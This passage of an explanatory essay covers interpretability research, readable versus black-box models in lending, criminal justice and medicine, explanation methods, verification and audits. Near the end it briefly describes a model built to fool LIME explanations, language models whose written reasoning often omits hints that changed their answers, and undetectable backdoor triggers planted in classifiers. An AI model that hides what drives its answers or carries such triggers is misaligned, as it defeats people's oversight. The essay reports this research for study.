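| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
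| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 61 million | 86.29% |

The main advantage is speed. The small MNIST network takes 0.625 microseconds per image on one processor core, compared with 14 microseconds for an ordinary network of similar accuracy.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) improved logic gate networks by applying the same small tree of gates at every position in an image. It also starts training with roughly 90% of each gate's weight on passing one input through unchanged. When the starting weights were random, signals in deep networks drifted towards 0.5 and the gradients became too small to be useful. On a programmable chip, a version with 16 million gates classifies a CIFAR-10 image in 24 nanoseconds with 80.17% accuracy. An earlier design with about the same accuracy took 45.6 microseconds.

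Making these networks larger doesn't reliably improve them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that as they added more small trees, the trees became more alike and accuracy levelled off. They added gates that select which group of trees to use for each image. This helped, but accuracy still reached only 13.35% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, and they acknowledge that logic gate networks remain less accurate than mature designs.

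### Can anyone read 48,000 gates?

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes logic networks as models whose decisions people can interpret directly. Individual gates, such as AND, are easy to understand, but at ten seconds per gate, reading the small MNIST network would take 133 hours, and reading the 61-million-gate network would take 19 years without a break. The reader would still have to work out what each wire means, because only the inputs and outputs are labelled in training, and many gates combine randomly chosen signals.

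Explanation queries aren't easier to answer for a logic gate network either, because it is a Boolean circuit. Training a network as a circuit removes the ambiguity about inputs between 0 and 1, but not the difficulties that networks share with circuits.

Smaller examples are more promising. Petersen and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a classic test called MONK-2, where the answer is yes if exactly two of six attributes have their first value. Decision-tree programs got about 70% right, a network of 72 gates got 90.9%, and an ordinary neural network got 100%. On census data about income, however, a network of 1,280 gates was longer than a linear model with 234 parameters and no more accurate, with both at 84.8%.

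Other researchers limit the form of the circuit as well as its gates. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), Perreault, Inoue and colleagues train networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that produce IF–THEN rules, including some for medical data. Li and colleagues, who found that few neurons in ordinary networks behave like gates, designed a model in which every neuron does. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) aims to learn exact combinations of AND, XOR and OR from only some rows of a truth table.

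In the distillation paper, a logic network is trained to imitate an ordinary network's graded answers and then replaces it. A bank that made decisions with the logic network could trace each one through its gates. If the bank kept using the original network, the logic network would not show why the original had turned anyone down, because it is not a translation of the original and might give some applicants a different answer.

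### Looking for circuits inside ordinary networks

Other researchers look for mechanistic circuits in networks that have already been trained. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out this programme after spending thousands of hours studying neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, and suggest that similar circuits form in different networks.

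One of their circuits detects curves. A curve detector receives signals from simpler detectors in the layer before, and the positive weights on those signals are arranged in a curve. At each point along that curve, the neuron responds to a short piece of curve at the matching angle. To test this account, the researchers used it to set all the weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

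Another circuit recognises dogs' heads. One group of neurons detects heads that face left, and another detects heads that face right. Each group suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to either direction. This resembles an OR gate, though the suppression makes it slightly like XOR.

Both accounts are incomplete. The curve detectors have many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain, and some signals reach the dog detectors without passing through the left and right groups. Neurons with several meanings are a bigger obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

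### One circuit in full

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to keep features from being spread over many neurons by limiting the connections between neurons during training. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

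They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a search program removed as much of the model as it could without making the answers much worse. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The simplest one closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

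1. Two neurons in an early layer receive a signal from the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that there is a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head (one of the units that move information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
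3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. If it is positive, the model closes with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single one.

The whole circuit has nine connections between 12 nodes, which are neurons, attention channels and the points where these read or write signals.

Gao and colleagues tested whether such circuits were sufficient by fixing every node outside them at its average value over the training data, and the models still did the tasks well. They then tested whether the circuits were necessary by fixing only the nodes inside them, and performance fell sharply. They don't regard these tests as conclusive, and Yavuz's experiment with capital cities showed how such tests can mislead.

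Predicting mistakes that nobody has seen yet is a better test of a circuit. One model decides how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal from all the opening brackets so far. The researchers predicted that this average would become too small in a very long list, and the model did close very long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

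The quotation-mark circuit covers only the model's choice between two tokens in one situation. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit is harder to isolate, because its six main channels have 283 connections and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

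### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding neurons without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

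They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate signals between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble the signal for a single one, and translated that change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task.

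*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of whole circuits and found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary model. However, the same weight can play different parts in different circuits, so explaining weights one by one does not yet explain the whole model.

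### Tracing one answer in a large model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied an existing large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released commercially in 2024. They trained a replacement for its neurons with 30 million features. Most features are inactive at any one time, and many are easy to label. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer, then removes the weak influences. The researchers then group similar features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.

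For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. The graph also has a shortcut that bypasses this two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. These tests are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for this question, but not that the graph contains everything that affects the answer.

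Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original signals exactly, so each graph fills the gap with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graphs also took the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so they showed what information moved between words but not why.

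Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. Gao and colleagues regard this as progress, but say it usually doesn't produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many attention heads. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for other companies' open models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing that feature will change the model's behaviour.

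### Short or complete

An exact translation is short only if the network has learned something simple. The six linear classifiers could replace 700,000 parameters because the network had learned a simple pattern of points in a plane. Any translation method that made the digit circuits equally short would have had to leave something out.

Language models can't be that simple, because they store many unrelated facts. The Dallas graph is readable partly because it concerns a single question. A complete account of how a model answers such questions for all fifty states would have to include each state's capital and cities, and those facts don't follow from any shorter rule. Gao and colleagues add that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

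Whether an incomplete circuit is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer. An incomplete circuit was enough to predict that the bracket counter would make errors on long lists. But if a bank found a small circuit in its model that linked income to approval, it could not conclude that an applicant's sex never affected the decision, because sex might act through parts of the model that the circuit left out.

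## Do high-stakes decisions need models that people cannot read?

Many decisions about loans, bail and parole don't need models that people cannot read, because a short list of rules can predict about as well as a complicated model. But when a decision depends on an image or a written case history, no readable model is nearly as accurate as the best neural networks, and refusing to use those networks could lead to more mistakes.

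### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against using unreadable models for high-stakes decisions rests on three premises. The first is that an explanation added to a model afterwards can be wrong. An explanation that matched the model in every case and worked the same way would be a readable version of the model, and we could use it instead. An explanation that predicts the model's answers well may still give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica reporters approximated COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

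The second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate on structured data, which means tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. The third is that when errors can ruin lives, the harm from relying on a flawed model outweighs the effort of building a readable one. People can check a readable model for mistakes and allow for facts it leaves out. For example, COMPAS does not include how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out.

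Rudin suggests a possible rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The rule doesn't cover cases where the readable model is slightly less accurate. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more mistakes. Rudin answers that work on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit had turned up no case where a complete black box was necessary. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes.

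### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its rates of correct and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

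In Dressel and Farid's 2018 study of the same county, COMPAS was right for 65.4% of defendants, and a linear model that used only age and number of previous convictions was right for 66.8%. A more flexible model with seven inputs scored 65.2%. None of these figures is impressive, since predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right about 55% of the time.

If Rudin is right that COMPAS is simple but secret, its results are weak evidence about whether complicated models are necessary. The flexible model is better evidence, because it could fit more complex patterns, but this did not improve its predictions.

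CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a fourth rule only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, but for this data CORELS took under a minute to find it and prove it was the best.

Another program, RiskSLIM, produces points systems like those doctors use. One of these systems predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives a 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, one point for age and one for having at least two arrests. Two points correspond to a risk of 73.1%.

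A readable model can still be unfair. The first CORELS rule predicts rearrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no earlier offences. But a defence lawyer can see that rule and challenge it, which isn't possible with a secret formula.

### Credit scores and a dangerous pneumonia model

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults, then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model and won a prize. It was an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Unlike a linear model, it can represent a benefit from extra income that levels off. According to Rudin, readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

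The best-known medical example began in the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

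A third model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent these patients home. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and possibly others they couldn't see, so they decided not to use it on patients.

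Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so the false link made the predictions more accurate.

Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia in 2015 with an additive model that also included curves for some pairs of inputs. It scored 0.858, slightly better than a random forest at 0.846. The model had learned the asthma pattern too, but doctors could see it in the graph for asthma and correct it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would have been less reliable, because the model could have learned the same pattern from other inputs that tend to accompany asthma. Readers can spot the error in the graph only if they know that asthma is dangerous, and they could easily miss an equally false link that sounded plausible.

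### Why a simple model is often nearly as good

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within a small margin, ε, of the best model's error.

Noise in the outcomes makes this set larger. Suppose the best possible rule is wrong for a third of people, roughly as in the Florida data, because their future depends on things nobody recorded. A second model that disagrees with the best rule on 3% of people will be wrong in two-thirds of those cases, so its accuracy will be only one percentage point lower. Without noise, it would be three points lower.

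With ten yes/no facts and all 1,024 combinations equally common, about 3 × 10²³ rules come within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy if there is no noise, and about 5 × 10⁵⁷ do with the noise.

Such a large set probably contains a simple model, but its size doesn't guarantee one. If the best rule were the parity of the ten facts, any decision tree within one point of it would need more than 960 leaves. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the extra condition that every complex model must have a simple one within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set then has room for several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops the argument formally.

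In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains that complex models trained on noisy data tend to do badly on new cases, which pushes analysts towards simpler ones anyway. Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin thinks he held this view because the simple models of his time were linear models and trees built by shortcuts, whereas computers can now find the best small tree in seconds or minutes.

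Listing the whole Rashomon set is usually impractical, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb. If very different methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, all score about the same, the set is probably large and a simpler model may do as well. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster way to find nearly all the near-optimal small trees for a data set, so that experts can choose among them.

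Having many good models also makes decisions more arbitrary. Two models that each differ from the best rule on 3% of people may differ from each other on 6%, so the choice between them could decide the outcome for 60 of every 1,000 defendants. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) treats this as a common problem in predicting reoffending.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that additive models, which people can read, can contradict one another about how an input affects the outcome even when they are equally accurate. Additive models that used very few inputs could also miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

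### When extra capacity helps

A network's ability to compute complicated functions improves its predictions only if the outcome depends on the inputs in a complicated way. An additive model uses a curve for each input where a linear model uses a weight, but it still can't compute XOR. Adding terms for pairs of inputs lets it compute XOR, but not parity on three inputs.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared such models on several data sets, including one on hourly bicycle rentals and one on diabetes.

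| Model | Error on bicycle rentals (lower is better) | AUC on diabetes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| Additive | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Additive with pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

Pairs of inputs matter in the bicycle data because the effect of the hour depends on the day. Eight in the morning is busy on a working day and quiet on a Sunday. In the diabetes data, the separate effects of the inputs already provide nearly all the available information, so a more expressive model could improve the predictions only a little.

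Koike also warns that the curves and contour maps in additive models can be too irregular for anyone to interpret. Replacing them with 15 smooth hills and valleys gave an error of 66.0 on the bicycle data. This was higher than the error of the ordinary model with pairs, but much lower than that of the model without pairs.

The gap in performance between readable and unreadable models can be large. *XNNTab* (2025) compared both kinds on seven data sets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on the second data set, so most of the gap came from the limits of linear models, but XGBoost still scored 0.098 higher than the tree.

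### What recent rankings show

Larger comparisons suggest that the best unreadable models do have an advantage on tables. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen data sets and ranked them by Elo, a rating system from chess. An ordinary random forest is rated 1,000, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten comparisons for every one it loses. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model with terms for pairs of inputs, reached 1,292 at best. The leader reached 1,569, which means it should do better than the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 83% of data sets.

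Unreadable models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table with some of the answers filled in, the network predicts the rest without further training. It ranked 11th of 99 entries on TabArena, with a rating of 1,676, behind other pretrained networks.

These results count against Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems. But Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that always won by a tenth of a percentage point would get the same rating as one that always won by ten points. A bank would need to know the size of the difference on its own data before deciding whether to give up a readable model.

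Comparisons among readable models don't settle the question either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets, but no black boxes. Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for short formulas were usually best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at yes/no questions, so an analyst may have to try several. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train.

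### Images, language and diagnosis

The strongest argument for unreadable models comes from images, speech and language. A single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing, so a short rule about such inputs is useless. The network first has to identify what the image or recording contains. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision and language. These problems also have little noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and this gives less reason to expect a simple model to perform nearly as well.

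Some networks for images are partly readable. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. However, an ordinary network still calculates the resemblance, so a user can see which two heads the model matched but not what made them similar.

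Medical diagnosis is a harder case for Rudin's argument, because the stakes are high and much of the evidence is in free text. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system uses several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, asking about the patient, ordering tests and revising their diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for 304 difficult published cases and a separate set of more typical emergency cases.

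| | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians (with reference materials on the difficult cases) | 36% | 47% |

Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the difficult cases right. Microsoft's diagnostic system runs on general-purpose language models, which nobody can read in full. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, that much of the improvement came from stronger language models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

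The cases were simulated, and the physicians were generalists working alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle the difficult ones. The study didn't measure whether any patient recovered sooner. Microsoft plans a hospital study with real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) already provides some evidence from real cases. It describes a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on emergency department records.

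Even with these limits, a lead of 47 percentage points is far larger than any difference between the models for predicting rearrest. A points system could not replace MAI-DxO, because someone would first have to turn each patient's history into a table and decide in advance which facts mattered.

A diagnosis is also easier to check than a prediction about reoffending. In one of the emergency cases, the model's output suggested that lupus, an immune disorder, was causing a patient's heart inflammation. A doctor can test for lupus without understanding how the model produced that suggestion. A judge has no comparable test for whether a defendant will reoffend, and if the defendant stays in prison, nobody may ever find out whether the prediction was right.

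### Treatments that nobody understands

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required doctors to understand why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. London argues that careful testing justifies these treatments and can justify an unreadable model in the same way. Insisting on a readable but less accurate model could harm patients.

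London adds that plausible explanations are often wrong in medicine. For example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats were associated with sudden death. A trial in 1989 found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

The comparison with drugs supports using unreadable models only if the models are tested the way drugs are. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while most tests of models measure how well they predict past records. The pneumonia network would have passed a test on past records. A trial in which doctors acted on its advice might have revealed the danger to people with asthma, but only after some of them had been harmed, which reading the model first would have avoided.

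Models can also fail when conditions change. Rudin describes a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some chest X-rays. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine, so the network's accuracy could fall if a hospital bought different machines. Aspirin works the same way in every hospital, so one successful trial is better evidence for a drug than for a network like this.

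### Do readable models help the people who use them?

Experiments on users have been less encouraging than the pneumonia case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh 2018, final version 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's inputs and weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The predictions were the same for both groups, so any difference in the participants' estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

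People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

Newer trials have mostly tested explanations added to models rather than readable models, with similar results. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from case descriptions. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without help. Advice from a good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if images showed which parts of the patient's X-ray had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the images didn't significantly reduce the harm, even when they highlighted irrelevant parts of the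 X-ray.

These experiments don't contradict the pneumonia case, because their participants had a different task. They judged one prediction at a time, and most of those in the apartment study had no expertise in the subject. The pneumonia researchers examined a whole model before any hospital used it, and knew enough medicine to recognise that the asthma rule was dangerous. A readable model will give a hospital little protection unless someone with that knowledge has time to examine it.

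## What can be checked and required when a model cannot be read?

A bank or hospital that can't read its model can still get explanations of single decisions, have a program prove limited facts about the model, and test it on real cases. Tests on real cases give the best evidence about ordinary use, and explanations are often unreliable. Neither shows what the model will do with unusual inputs. European and American laws on such models mainly require information about performance or reasons for single decisions, and none of the laws discussed here requires a model that people can read.

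### Four explanations of one refusal

The bank approves anyone with 3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 5. An applicant who has b and c but not a or d scores 4, so the bank refuses the loan. Gaining either a or d would have been enough for approval.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains a decision like this using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original, and reports the linear model's weights as the explanation.

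Four yes/no facts allow only 16 possible applicants, so we can use them all. The person running the method decides how quickly a copy's importance should fall as it becomes less like the original. The table shows the results when each changed fact halves the importance and when each divides it by ten.

Shapley values involve a similar choice. The method reveals the applicant's facts to the model one by one, so it needs stand-in values for the facts it hasn't revealed yet. These could come from a random applicant, or from an ideal one for whom all four facts are true.

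| Method | Lacks a | Has b | Has c | Lacks d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, importance halves | −0.74 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| LIME, importance divided by ten | −0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.75 |
| Shapley, random stand-in | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Shapley, ideal stand-in | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

Each of the four rows is a correct answer to a different question. The last row assigns equal responsibility to a and d, because an ideal applicant could lose either one and still get the loan, but not both. Someone who saw only the first row might think d hardly mattered, although changing d alone would have reversed the decision.

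### Disagreement and faithfulness

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their work. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, many chose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

Disagreement between explanations doesn't reveal which one is wrong, so researchers also test whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model does. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another. This erases what the network has learned, so an explanation of that learning should change. Some methods for highlighting important pixels passed this test, but others still produced nearly the same pictures, which suggests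 that they were mostly highlighting edges in the photograph.

Explanations can also be faked. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that classified real defendants by race alone but used an irrelevant input whenever a case looked artificial. LIME's altered copies looked artificial, so its explanations attributed the model's decisions to the irrelevant input. The trick worked less well against SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values.

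Honest models can have the same problem, because they too may behave oddly on unrealistic copies. Amir and colleagues studied filters for unrealistic inputs and found that expressive power can help, because a network or a decision tree can incorporate such a filter, while a linear model can't, assuming P ≠ NP.

Language models can write their own explanations, but these may leave out what influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint led the model to change its answer to match, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

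A counterfactual explanation is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. If a bank tells an applicant "you would have got the loan if you had d", anyone with access to the model can rerun it with that change and see whether the decision is different. There is no equally simple test for an importance score.

### How a program proves that a decision is stable

A verification program tries to prove that a statement holds for every input in some region, including untested ones. The earlier loan network adds three scores between 0 and 1 to get s, and approves if ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) is at least ½. An applicant with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has s = 1.8, so the output is 0.8 and the bank approves. A verification program could check whether errors of up to 0.09 in each score could reverse that decision.

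The program starts with the range of each neuron. With those errors, s lies between 1.53 and 2.07, so the first neuron outputs between 0.53 and 1.07 and the second between 0 and 0.07. Subtracting the second neuron's highest value from the first one's lowest gives 0.46, which is below ½, so the proof fails.

But the two extremes can't happen together, since the first neuron is lowest when s is lowest, and the second is then 0. The program can discover this by splitting the problem into two cases:

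- If s is at most 2, the second neuron is off and the output is s − 1, which is at least 0.53.
- If s is above 2, both neurons are on and the output is exactly 1.

The bank approves in both cases, which completes the proof.

Splitting can take a lot of computation, because 50 neurons that could each be on or off give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. Modern programs therefore try a faster method first. Over any limited range, a ReLU's output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Using this line instead of the single number 0.07 preserves some of the connection between the neurons, and here it gives a lower limit of 0.53 without any splitting.

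### What the tools can prove

Verification is most useful when the inputs have clear meanings. In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied their program Reluplex to experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They checked requirements that covered whole classes of situations, such as when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Nobody can write a comparable requirement for "looks like pneumonia" in terms of pixels, so for images, verification programs usually prove only that slight changes to one picture won't alter the answer.

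Developers compare their programs at an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams worked on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. Recent problems have involved VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights, though some let only a few pixels vary. When a program fails to solve a problem, the cause may be the program rather than the network. In the 2022 competition, two programs with similar overall results on one type of network each solved many problems that the other couldn't.

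Results also depend heavily on how much the input may vary. De Palma and colleagues (2023) trained networks to be easy to verify and tested them on CIFAR-10, the data set with ten kinds of object. One network classified 80% of the test images correctly, and the researchers proved that 63% of them would stay correct if every pixel's brightness changed by up to two levels out of 255. Another network, trained for changes of up to eight levels, classified 53% correctly, with proofs for 35%. So a network that is easier to verify may make more mistakes.

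For larger networks, a statistical version of the proof is possible. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a network classify many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and took a vote. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that small changes to the image won't change the winner, apart from a small chance that the sample of copies was misleading. The method doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, so it works for networks of almost any size, but the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network.

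Even a complete proof of stability does not show that the decision was right. The pneumonia network could have given the same dangerous advice for a patient with asthma across the entire region, and a verifier would have certified it as stable. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can make a network change its answer inside a region that a verifier had declared safe.

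### Trials, audits and monitoring

A randomised trial can show whether using a model helps people, even if nobody understands the model. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, compared two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is ordinary practice. In the other, an AI system sorted the X-rays by risk, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk ones. Results from 2025 showed that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

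Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on old records, but it applies to one system in one country's screening programme.

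Models can perform much worse in a new setting. The developer of a sepsis warning system used in hundreds of American hospitals reported an AUC of at least 0.76. Wong and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the system missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Average results can hide harm to a particular group, so auditors compare groups. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The model predicted costs as a substitute for illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The auditors needed patients' records, the scores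 and the knowledge that the model predicted costs, but they didn't have to follow its calculations.

An audit can't show which kind of equality matters. Suppose that two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and that 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. A model flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 40% of the people in group A who won't reoffend (200 of 500), compared with 10% in group B (80 of 800). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no model that flags some people rightly and others wrongly can make all three percentages equal across the groups.

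A model's performance on small groups is also hard to audit. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 people from a minority, its true error rate for that minority could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Monitoring after release can catch changes that a trial missed, if someone learns the right answers. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. If its model wrongly rejects a whole group, the bank may never discover the mistake from its records. It could approve a few applicants at random from those the model rejects, but it would have to accept the losses on those loans.

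### What passing a test leaves open

We can learn much more from testing a linear model than from testing a network. A linear model with 20 inputs has 20 weights and a constant, so its scores for 21 suitably chosen applicants determine its score for everyone else. A network's answers in some cases don't determine its answers in the others unless we know something about its size or training. Adding one neuron can reverse the answer for a single combination of yes/no facts without changing any other. With 60 facts, a million different test cases cover about one combination in a trillion. Whatever answers we choose for the remaining combinations, some network gives those answers and passes all the tests.

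Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to plant a hidden trigger in any classifier, so that anyone with a secret key can get the answer they want by slightly altering an input. If certain digital signatures are secure, no efficient tester can detect the trigger just by submitting inputs.

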